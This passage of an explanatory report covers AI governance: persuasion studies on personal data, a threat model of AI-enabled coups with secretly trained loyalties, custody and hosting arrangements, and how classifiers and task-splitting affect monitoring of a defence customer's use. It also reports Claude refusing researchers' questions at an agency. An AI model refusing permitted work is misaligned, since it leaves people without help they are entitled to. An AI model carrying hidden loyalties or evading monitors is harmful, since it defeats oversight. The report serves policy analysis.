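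In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen compares AI assistants with social media. She worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. Her argument is mostly about incentives. AI companies need a great deal of money for computing power, and customers can easily switch to a rival because the leading models are quite similar. An assistant that has learned a user's habits gives the user a reason to stay, and the company can also use what the assistant has learned to sell the user things.

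Bogen expects assistants to mix parts of life that people keep apart. Someone might use the same assistant to write work emails and interpret a blood test, and later have it negotiate with a life insurer. She also doubts that outsiders will be able to detect the harm. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its personalised advertising, saying they had violated users' privacy, which the researchers and regulators disputed. Private chats are even harder to study than a public feed.

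An introduction to the essay by Helen Toner describes how Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless or vulnerable, and sold that information to advertisers. A chatbot company would hardly need to infer such moments, since users often tell the chatbot how they feel. The comparison is weaker as a prediction of what chatbot companies will do, because many people pay for AI assistants by subscription. This gives companies income that social media mostly lacked, and a company that annoyed its subscribers could lose them.

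### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

If knowing more about a person makes it easier to change her mind, a company with a billion users' chats could influence elections as well as purchases. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) cites three studies to support this concern. In the best known, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The personalised arguments were up to six times as persuasive as those written by people.

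That figure compares AI with humans, so it doesn't show what personalisation added. Measuring that requires comparing the same model with and without personal data. In the Zurich researchers' draft, AI arguments tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender and politics succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 17% for untailored ones. The researchers never formally published the study because the forum's users hadn't known they were subjects and were angry when they found out.

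The table shows that experiment with three others.

| Experiment | Personal data | What personalisation did |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich study on Reddit | Traits inferred from past posts | Success rose from 17% to 18% |
| Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*; 900 people in online debates | Age, gender, education, politics and similar facts | GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents with the data, but not without it |
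| Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*; 8,587 people | Demographic and political facts | No statistically detectable gain |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*; about 77,000 people and 19 models | Facts and opinions that participants had given | A gain of less than one percentage point |

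Salvi and colleagues found the largest effect. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81% higher than with a human debater. But their experiment was much smaller than the other debate and dialogue experiment. In the largest experiment, training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. This evidence suggests that a propagandist with a persuasive model and no user data would do nearly as well as one who also had user data.

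None of these experiments gave the model the contents of a memory store. The models had a few facts, or at most a hundred or so posts, and a single message or conversation to use them in. An assistant with two years of someone's chats has a record of which arguments she has accepted, and it can wait for a good moment. She may also trust it. These differences could matter a lot or hardly at all, and an experiment using real, long-term memories, with their owners' consent, would help show which.

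Access to conversations can also give power without persuasion. Anyone with the transcript could blackmail a person who told a chatbot about an affair. Someone planning a campaign could use many people's chats to choose whom to approach, even if everyone got the same message. Ireri also mentions a lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, which alleges that ChatGPT's memory built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. She cautions that it is hard to show that memory features caused such harm.

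### Exclusive access to the AI itself

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a more drastic argument about concentrated power. The paper, from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. It argues that if AI systems could do most of their work, a few people could take power without much help from others.

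They identify three conditions that would make this easier:

- AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of a company or government, and replace staff who might have refused an order.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that others then use, for instance in the armed forces.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. It could run a great many copies at once, which would give it a skilled workforce that nobody else could match.

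Deployment choices affect the third condition most directly. A company that uses its best model internally for months before releasing it has exclusive access for that time. For the argument to hold, the model must be capable enough, the lead over rivals must be large, and the company's staff and the government must fail to notice or to act. But competing developers have tended to catch up within months, and a group with excellent plans would still need control of physical force. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI progress could speed up once AI does most AI research, so that a lead of a few months would matter much more than it does today.

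Very little of this depends on user data, and deleting every stored conversation would leave all three conditions in place. The conversations would still be useful in supporting roles, such as finding likely opponents, learning which officers are in debt, or following the public mood from hour to hour. Until recently, a secret police force with a billion transcripts would have needed a huge number of people to read them, and any of those people might have revealed what it was doing. AI removes the need for human readers, so a store of conversations becomes more dangerous as the models that can read it improve.

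The two kinds of exclusive access therefore call for different safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has them to itself. Sharing private conversations in the same way would increase the risk, since every new holder could also misuse them.

### Custody rules inside a company

Suppose an engineer at the developer wants to read the chats of a journalist who has criticised the company. Several rules could stop him or leave evidence of what he did.

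Under a rule of least access, staff can open only the data their current task requires, and only until the task is finished. An engineer repairing the search function, for example, might get artificial chats to test it on. OpenAI described a rule of this kind when it said that only a small, audited team could open the preserved chats, but outsiders have only the company's account of how the rule works.

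With two-person approval, the engineer needs a colleague's agreement before the system shows him a named user's chats. If one employee in a hundred would abuse this access, and the company picked the two independently, both would be abusers in only one case in 10,000. But their decisions aren't independent if they share a boss who wants the chats. For requests from senior managers, the second approver should be someone they can't dismiss.

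Tamper-evident logs record every access in such a way that later changes show. For each entry eᵢ, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if its input changes at all:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces of text. Each code depends on the one before it, so if the engineer alters entry 500, the codes from 500 onwards no longer match. An administrator with full control could recompute them all, so the company should regularly give the latest code to someone outside the company. The log doesn't prevent the engineer from reading the chats, and it doesn't help if he can reach the data by a route the software doesn't record.

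A minimum group size lets analysts work with totals, but it has the weaknesses described above. The company also has to limit how many slightly different questions an analyst can ask about the same people.

Outside audits test whether the company follows its other rules. A 2020 FTC order requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of each new or changed use of consumer data, and to get an independent assessment of its whole privacy programme every two years. The advocacy groups that wrote to the FTC argued that using chats for advertising clearly required a risk assessment. They asked the FTC to confirm whether it had reviewed one, since the public had no way of knowing.

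The dispute over OpenAI's search tools suggests that auditors should test such tools themselves. For more than two years, the court and the news organisations relied largely on OpenAI's own account of what its systems could do. An auditor who could run a test search would have settled the question in far less time, whichever side turns out to be right. That auditor would also be able to read the chats, and so would need to work under the same rules as anyone else with that access.

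### Privacy against the detection of misuse

All of these rules make it harder to spy on users, and most also make it harder to catch users who are doing harm. As an invented example, suppose people have a billion chats in a week and one in 100,000 involves serious misuse, so 10,000 chats are harmful. The company can set its scanner to flag more chats or fewer, and staff read whatever it flags.

| | Sensitive scanner | Cautious scanner |
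|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful chats flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Share of innocent chats flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Harmful chats that staff find | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Harmful chats missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Innocent chats that staff read | about 1,000,000 | about 100,000 |

Even with the cautious scanner, about 94% of the chats that staff read are innocent. A better scanner would improve both columns, but misuse is so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary chats accounts for most of what staff read.

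A company can reduce the conflict by limiting how much data each person can see. Software can scan everything, analysts can see group-level data, and a few investigators can open individual chats after a flag and with a second person's approval. The company can delete unflagged chats after 30 days and keep flagged ones longer. Anthropic's retention periods follow roughly this pattern.

Short retention, however, makes slow misuse harder to investigate. Someone who spreads a harmful project over six months and several accounts may never write a message that the scanner flags. By the time investigators learn of the project from another source, the company will have deleted the early chats. Keeping all chats for six months would let investigators reconstruct the project, but it would also give courts, intruders and the company's own managers access to six months of everyone's conversations.

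Zero data retention is the strongest choice for privacy. OpenAI could not have given the New York Times any chats covered by it, and could not review them later if a customer turned out to be building a weapon. It could still scan each request as it arrived, but it would have to recognise the danger at that moment. Letting users keep the memory themselves would create much the same difficulty.

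## Who can change, watch or stop an agent under each way of hosting it?

If the heating firm kept its assistant's memory on an office computer, it would still send parts of that memory to the developer with every request, because the model runs on the developer's machines. To keep those parts private, the firm could use servers built so that their owner cannot read the requests, or download a model and run everything itself.

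The table covers the invoice assistant under these four arrangements. "Monitor" includes reading a part's contents. In all four, the assistant can add to its own memory if the harness allows it, and the mail and accounting companies can revoke its credentials.

| Arrangement | Part | Update | Monitor | Cut off | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts everything | Model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
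| | Harness | Developer; firm sets permissions | Developer; firm in part | Developer, firm | Developer |
| | Memory | Developer, firm | Developer, firm | Developer, firm | Developer; firm by export |
| Firm holds harness and memory | Model | Developer | Developer; firm sees requests and answers | Developer; firm can stop using it | Developer |
| | Harness | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| | Memory | Firm | Firm; developer sees what each request contains | Firm | Firm |
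| Secure hardware | Model | Developer, in published releases | Firm sees requests and answers; host's staff see neither | Developer; firm can stop using it | Developer |
| | Harness and memory | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Downloaded weights | Model | Firm | Firm | Firm | Anyone with the files |
| | Harness and memory | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |

When the developer hosts everything, it can change the assistant without the firm's knowledge. Suppose the developer alters how the harness summarises old emails, and the new summaries leave out dates. The assistant then chases Harlow a week early, although nobody at the firm has changed a setting. The developer can also repair the fault for thousands of firms in an afternoon, including those that never noticed it.

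Some hosts let business customers hold a key to their stored data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes one such service. A firm could make its stored records unreadable by withdrawing its key. But the host has to decrypt the records whenever the assistant uses them, so the key offers less protection then.

### Memory that the customer resends

In the second arrangement, the developer supplies only the model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls requests to its models "independent and stateless", so the firm's harness can keep the history itself and resend it each time, as chat software does. For invoice 1047, the exchange would go like this:

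1. The firm's harness makes a list of the standing instructions, the notes on Harlow and the bookkeeper's request. It sends the list with a setting that tells OpenAI not to store the response.
2. The model returns a request to look up the invoice.
3. The harness adds this output to the list, checks the firm's permissions, fetches the invoice and adds that too.
4. It sends the whole list again.
5. When the job is done, the harness saves a note of Harlow's promise on the firm's computer.

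If the firm's programmer forgot to change the storage setting, OpenAI would keep each response for 30 days by default. OpenAI also offers a "conversation" feature that stores the history without the 30-day limit. So a few words in the firm's code can determine whether OpenAI holds the assistant's history.

The firm gains the most control from running the harness, because it can then log or refuse any tool request, stop a job halfway through, or send the next job to another developer's model. The original developer can still read each request to its model as it arrives, and change or retire the model.

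### State that the customer holds but cannot read

Resending the whole list with every call gets expensive in long jobs. If a job takes 20 calls to the model and each adds 2,000 tokens to the list, the harness sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens in total, although the final list contains only 40,000. OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens even when it stores the history itself.

Compaction reduces this total. When the list passes a length the customer sets, the developer's server replaces older material with a shorter item. If this happened after the tenth call and the new item took 2,000 tokens, the total would fall to 240,000 tokens, not counting those used to make the item.

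OpenAI's guide to compaction calls this item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The server encrypts it, and the customer stores it and sends it back. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the user's messages stay readable, while the assistant's messages, tool requests, tool results and reasoning go into the encrypted item.

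OpenAI also encrypts the model's reasoning, the working that the model produces before an answer. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older models o3 and o4-mini, explains what happens for customers with zero data retention:

1. The server encrypts the reasoning, returns it with the model's output and keeps no copy.
2. The customer's harness includes the encrypted text in its next request.
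3. The server decrypts it in working memory, without writing it to disk, and the model uses it.
4. The server discards it, then encrypts any new reasoning and returns that.

A customer could refuse to send back reasoning text it cannot read, but quality would drop somewhat. In OpenAI's own tests, including the reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

The firm would therefore hold a memory that it cannot read. It could delete an encrypted item or leave it out of a request, but it could not correct a sentence within it. If the item contained the lesson that threats of court action work on customers short of money, the firm could not find it by searching its files.

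The firm also could not take the item elsewhere. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* lets customers keep such items in their own databases but requires them to return the items unchanged. An item may not work even under a second account with the same developer. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes a fault in LiteLLM, software that distributes requests among AI services. When LiteLLM sent a follow-up request under a different account key from the first, the request failed because OpenAI's service could not process the encrypted items.

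The firm can avoid much of this problem by keeping a readable record during the job, since every message, tool request and tool result passes through its harness. It can also turn compaction off and write its own summaries. It still would not see the full reasoning, because OpenAI, citing safety, shows customers only a summary.

The firm also keeps control of its permissions when some of the agent's state is hidden from it. OpenAI's automatic compaction can save descriptions of the available tools inside the encrypted item, but for a connected server it saves only a label, and the customer has to supply the address and credentials again.

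### How a server proves what software it runs

With ordinary hosting, only the developer's promises and internal rules stop its staff from reading a request on its servers. Secure hardware can make reading it technically difficult. The best-known large example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that Apple devices send to the cloud. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple requires that nobody but the user can see the data, "not even Apple staff", and that the servers keep nothing after they respond.

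A phone needs some evidence of this before it sends anything. Remote attestation is a method by which a server proves to another machine which software it is running. An extract from Apple's security guide on ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, describes the server's part in the process, and a copy of Apple's announcement on ComputerBase describes the phone's part. In simplified form, it works like this:

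1. Apple records each release of the server software in a public log.
2. When a server starts, a separate security processor checks the software and measures it. The measurement is a hash of the software, like the codes in a tamper-evident log.
3. The processor also creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to the server, but only the private key, which the processor protects, can decrypt it.
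4. The server sends the phone a signed statement containing the measurement and the public key.
5. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public log.
6. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only that server can open it.

The phone goes ahead only if the measurement is in the log and the signature covering both the measurement and the server's public key is valid. It then encrypts the request with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the server's public key, and sends the encrypted request and the encrypted key.

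If an Apple engineer altered the software to save a copy of every request, the software's measurement would change. If he left the altered version out of the log, phones would not use the server. If he added it, outside researchers could examine the release and might find the change. He also could not log in to a running server and look, because, according to Apple (quoted in Gruber, 2024), the servers have no remote command line and none of the usual debugging tools.

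Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. A release with an accidental leak would pass every check until someone found the leak. To encourage people to look, Apple published the source code of some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that rewards for finding security flaws start at $50,000.

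Users also have to trust the hardware, since a faulty or compromised security chip could sign a false statement. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version that runs on Google's cloud and relies on security features from NVIDIA, Intel and Google to meet the same requirements.

The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple's promise to leave no trace can be true when a model only answers requests. But if Apple trained a model on those requests, that model would retain some of the data.

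If the invoice assistant's developer offered servers like these, the servers would keep no notes about Harlow, so the firm would have to store the memory itself. The developer could no longer read the firm's requests and its staff could not review suspicious chats, so any check for misuse would have to run automatically inside the published software or on the firm's machine. The developer could still publish a new release or refuse to serve the firm. The bookkeeper could not learn from a valid attestation whether the model treats late-paying customers fairly.

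### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

Under any of the first three arrangements, a developer can still withdraw its model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor, an AI coding tool that offered models from several developers. SpaceX had just bought Cursor. In February, SpaceX had merged with xAI, which competes with OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. On 28 August, OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, that it would stop supplying models on 12 November. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing models but get no new ones.

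OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, its next, more capable model.

*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived instead of cutting it off. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and neither company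 disclosed the financial terms.

OpenAI's power to cut Cursor off may have helped it win those protections. This is hard to tell because OpenAI has explained neither its change of mind nor what the protections require, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* complains. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw, since it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued in September that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument". A developer can use the same power to stop a customer it believes is dangerous or to put pressure on a competitor, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it is doing.

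Cursor was better placed than most operators to withstand the loss of OpenAI's models. Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*, reports that a Cursor co-founder claimed these models handled only 5% of its AI traffic, though the co-founder had an obvious reason to play down the damage. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly.

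The heating firm has one assistant and no special contract. If the developer hosts everything and cuts off access, the firm loses the model, the harness and perhaps the notes on every customer. If the firm holds its own harness and readable notes, it can connect them to another model, probably after some adjustment, and would lose only the encrypted items.

### What the owner of a local system controls

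A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't face this risk, because no developer can see its requests, change its model or switch it off. If one version of the model writes good reminders, the firm can keep using it for ten years.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open memory system that people can connect to their agents and run entirely on their own hardware. The owner decides where memories are stored and which users can read them. She can export memories, erase them and get a receipt, look up what the system held on an earlier date, and check an audit log for tampering. She can also connect the system to an outside AI provider, but can't control what the provider does with the text it receives.

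The paper's main finding is that owning a system does not ensure that it works. The developers found that ten mechanisms they had built and connected in their own software had either no effect or an effect nobody could observe, and that none of them produced an error message.

One was supposed to learn which ways of searching the memory gave useful results. For each option it kept two numbers, α for success and β for failure, and estimated the option's value as α/(α + β). Two components labelled the same items differently, so no user feedback reached it, and it counted each use as half a success and half a failure. An option that began with α = β = 1 would have α = β = 1 + n/2 after n uses, so its estimate would stay at one half. The developers found this pattern in all 459 options they checked, after 5,657 uses.

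Another mechanism was meant to forget less trusted memories sooner, but it had no effect because it looked up the trust scores in the wrong database table and found none. An owner who relied on it to clear out doubtful notes would have kept them all.

Bhardwaj and colleagues withdrew their earlier claims about the learning feature and repaired it. In a controlled test of 120 searches, the estimates changed only with the repair. They note that this doesn't show how well the feature works in ordinary use. Because they could read the stored data directly, they could find faults that a customer of a hosted service would have little chance of finding. But they had written the software, whereas a heating firm with twelve staff would have to find such faults itself or hire someone who could. It would also have to install security updates, make backups and keep intruders out.

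### Separating memory from the model

Some designers want to combine a powerful hosted model with memory that the host doesn't store, an approach Bhardwaj and colleagues sum up as "Rent the LLM, own the memory". The customer's software keeps the full profile, selects the parts each request needs, and sends them to a model that stores nothing. Because the model's developer never has the full profile, it can't sell, leak or hand it over. The customer can also use several developers' models without giving the full profile to any of them.

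But each request still sends some of the firm's notes to the developer. Suppose the firm has 2,000 notes and its software includes six of them, chosen at random, in every request. The chance that a given note has not reached the developer after R requests is (1 − 6/2,000)^R. After 1,000 requests this is about 5%, so a developer that kept and linked the requests would have about 95% of the notes. If the firm divided the requests equally among four developers, each would still see about 53%.

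Some notes come up every day and others never, so the developer would probably see fewer notes than if retrieval were random, though they would be the ones the firm uses most. The firm could replace Harlow's name with a number before sending a request, but "the bakery that owes £4,200 for a new boiler" may identify Harlow just as well. Separation therefore protects the firm much better if the host also deletes requests immediately or uses attested servers.

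Separation also gives more power to whoever runs the memory layer. New America notes that encryption between a user and a service no longer protects data once an agent has to read it, so the user must trust the software that coordinates the agent. If the heating firm bought its memory layer from another company, that company might hold the full profile that the developer no longer had. It could also decide what every model sees, and if it left out Harlow's promise to pay, even an honest model could write an unfair letter.

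As with short retention periods, the model's developer would find slow misuse harder to detect. Under zero data retention, OpenAI makes customers responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies. It is also working on a compromise called Private Safety Processing. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the system looks for patterns across related requests and returns limited safety signals, while the content stays on the customer's machines or under encryption keys the customer controls.

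OpenAI's *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention* gave September 2026 as the planned start and promised a technical paper. How well the compromise works will depend on what the signals reveal and whether a customer who wants to hide misuse can interfere with the checks.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

Suppose a developer discovers that a series of questions gets its model to give working instructions for a biological weapon. If the developer hosts the model, it can block those questions within hours, search whatever logs it has for people who have already asked them, and shut the model down if the block fails.

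If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can only publish a corrected version and ask them to install it. If there were copies on 50,000 machines and 95% of owners updated, 2,500 dangerous copies would remain. Anyone who wanted the instructions would be among the least likely to update. The developer could sue someone who broke the licence, but it would first have to find out who was using the model and for what, and it receives no record of either.

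The owner of the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards. A filter that runs outside the model is a separate program, which the owner can leave out. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but further training can weaken it, sometimes by accident. Shao and colleagues saw a model become less safe while it was being trained only on coding problems.

Some developers keep their models on servers they control for this reason. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, for instance, specifies cloud-only use with safeguards that OpenAI runs itself. This control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. If an intruder copied them, the developer would be in the same position as if it had published them.

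How much it matters that a model can't be recalled depends on what the model can do. A small model that writes payment reminders can do limited harm, and the heating firm could reasonably prefer an assistant that nobody else can read or switch off. If that assistant began sending threats, the mail company could still block the account. A model that gives its owner dangerous instructions on an offline computer is not subject to a similar outside check.

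## Can a developer use hosting to limit what a government does with its model?

OpenAI relies partly on cloud hosting to limit how its models are used by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. OpenAI reached its agreement with the department hours after Anthropic's talks with it collapsed. The two companies wanted similar limits but had very different means of enforcing them. The department is also a far more powerful customer than Cursor or a heating firm, because it can punish a supplier that refuses.

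### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The most detailed public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

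In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

An Anthropic executive then questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the company did not object to that use, but officials still cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

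On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

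Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal late that night, according to Reuters, and published its main terms the next day. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated.

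Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the courts could reach opposite results on the same facts.

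| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
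| Practical effect | Blocks one designation and the wider bans | Lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it |

Much of the argument was about what Anthropic could do to Claude Gov once it was in use. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. By the time Lin ruled, the department had backed away from that claim. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change the deployed model or shut it down.

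In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority still upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

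According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

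On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

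The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. But RedState's account of the appeals ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

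### What OpenAI agreed with the department

OpenAI set three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI describes several ways of enforcing them:

- **Cloud-only hosting.** The models run in data centres, and the department sends requests to them.
- **No edge devices.** An edge device is a computer in the field, such as one inside a drone. OpenAI does not install its models on these.
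- **Safeguards that OpenAI runs.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the set of protections around the model. It also does not supply versions without safety training.
- **Classifiers it can update.** A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as ordinary and suspicious. OpenAI can change what its classifiers look for when it learns of a new kind of misuse.
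- **Cleared staff.** OpenAI engineers with security clearance work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
- **Contract terms.** OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it.

The contract lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit monitoring with some constraints. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers personal data that the department buys, which matters because US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the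 service.

Some of the contract's wording is still loose. A ban on *intentional* surveillance may not cover a project that targets foreigners and collects Americans' data along the way. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to them as they stand today. But in the published extracts, only the department's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date.

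| | Claude Gov before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Two outright bans | All lawful purposes, with limits that mostly follow existing law and policy |
| Can the developer see requests? | No | Not stated |
| Automatic checks | Software scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
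| Can the developer change the safeguards in use? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |

Anthropic therefore had firmer written limits but almost no way to know whether the department followed them. OpenAI accepted weaker wording and says its hosting makes up for the difference.

### What a classifier can tell from one request

OpenAI claims that its architecture lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Classifiers could probably catch a blatant breach, such as a request to list everyone in Ohio who has criticised the president. They would be much less likely to catch a project that staff had divided into ordinary tasks.

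Suppose an office in the department buys location records collected by phone apps and wants the names of people who attended a protest.

1. An analyst asks the model to tidy a table of device numbers, times and map coordinates.
2. A colleague asks which devices spend most nights in the same place.
3. Another colleague asks for a program that matches coordinates to street addresses.
4. The office runs the program on its own computers, keeps the devices that were near the protest, and adds names from a purchased marketing list.

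None of the three requests contains a name or mentions a protest, and the last step does not use the model. A delivery company might send the same requests. A classifier checking a single request can process the text and whatever data the analyst included, but it can't determine where the data came from or what the office will do with the answer.

The problem would remain even with a much better classifier. If x is a request, the odds that it belongs to a surveillance project are:

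odds after seeing x = odds before × P(x | surveillance) / P(x | legitimate work)

If the request is equally common in both kinds of work, the fraction is 1 and the classifier has learned nothing.

Linking requests makes misuse easier to detect because many weak clues can together be strong evidence. Suppose one project in 10,000 is illegal surveillance, and such a project is 1.2 times as likely as a legitimate one to send each request. One request barely changes the odds. Fifty linked requests multiply them by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, which brings the probability of illegal surveillance to about 48%. If ten people sent five of those requests each and the software assessed each person separately, the probability would be only about 0.025% for each of them. These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates how much linking would help in practice because it treats every request as independent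 evidence.

OpenAI would therefore need to keep requests from many staff, perhaps for months, and search them together. It has not said whether it can do this on a classified network, where the department has good reason to limit what a private company stores. Anthropic's Clio found a network of spam accounts by comparing conversations, but Anthropic already held those conversations. An engineer with a security clearance who knew what an office was working on might notice something software would miss, though the department could decide how much to tell her.

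OpenAI's argument about weapons is stronger but incomplete. The company says cloud hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on an edge device. That is a good argument for a drone that must keep fighting after it loses its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose targets in advance for another system to attack, or direct a drone whose link still works. In those cases, any limit on the model's use would depend on the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

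Cloud hosting may let OpenAI detect crude violations, and it lets the company stop supplying the model. On the public evidence, OpenAI is still far from being able to verify that no violations occur. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing as a competitor who had just lost the department's business.

### What happens if OpenAI objects

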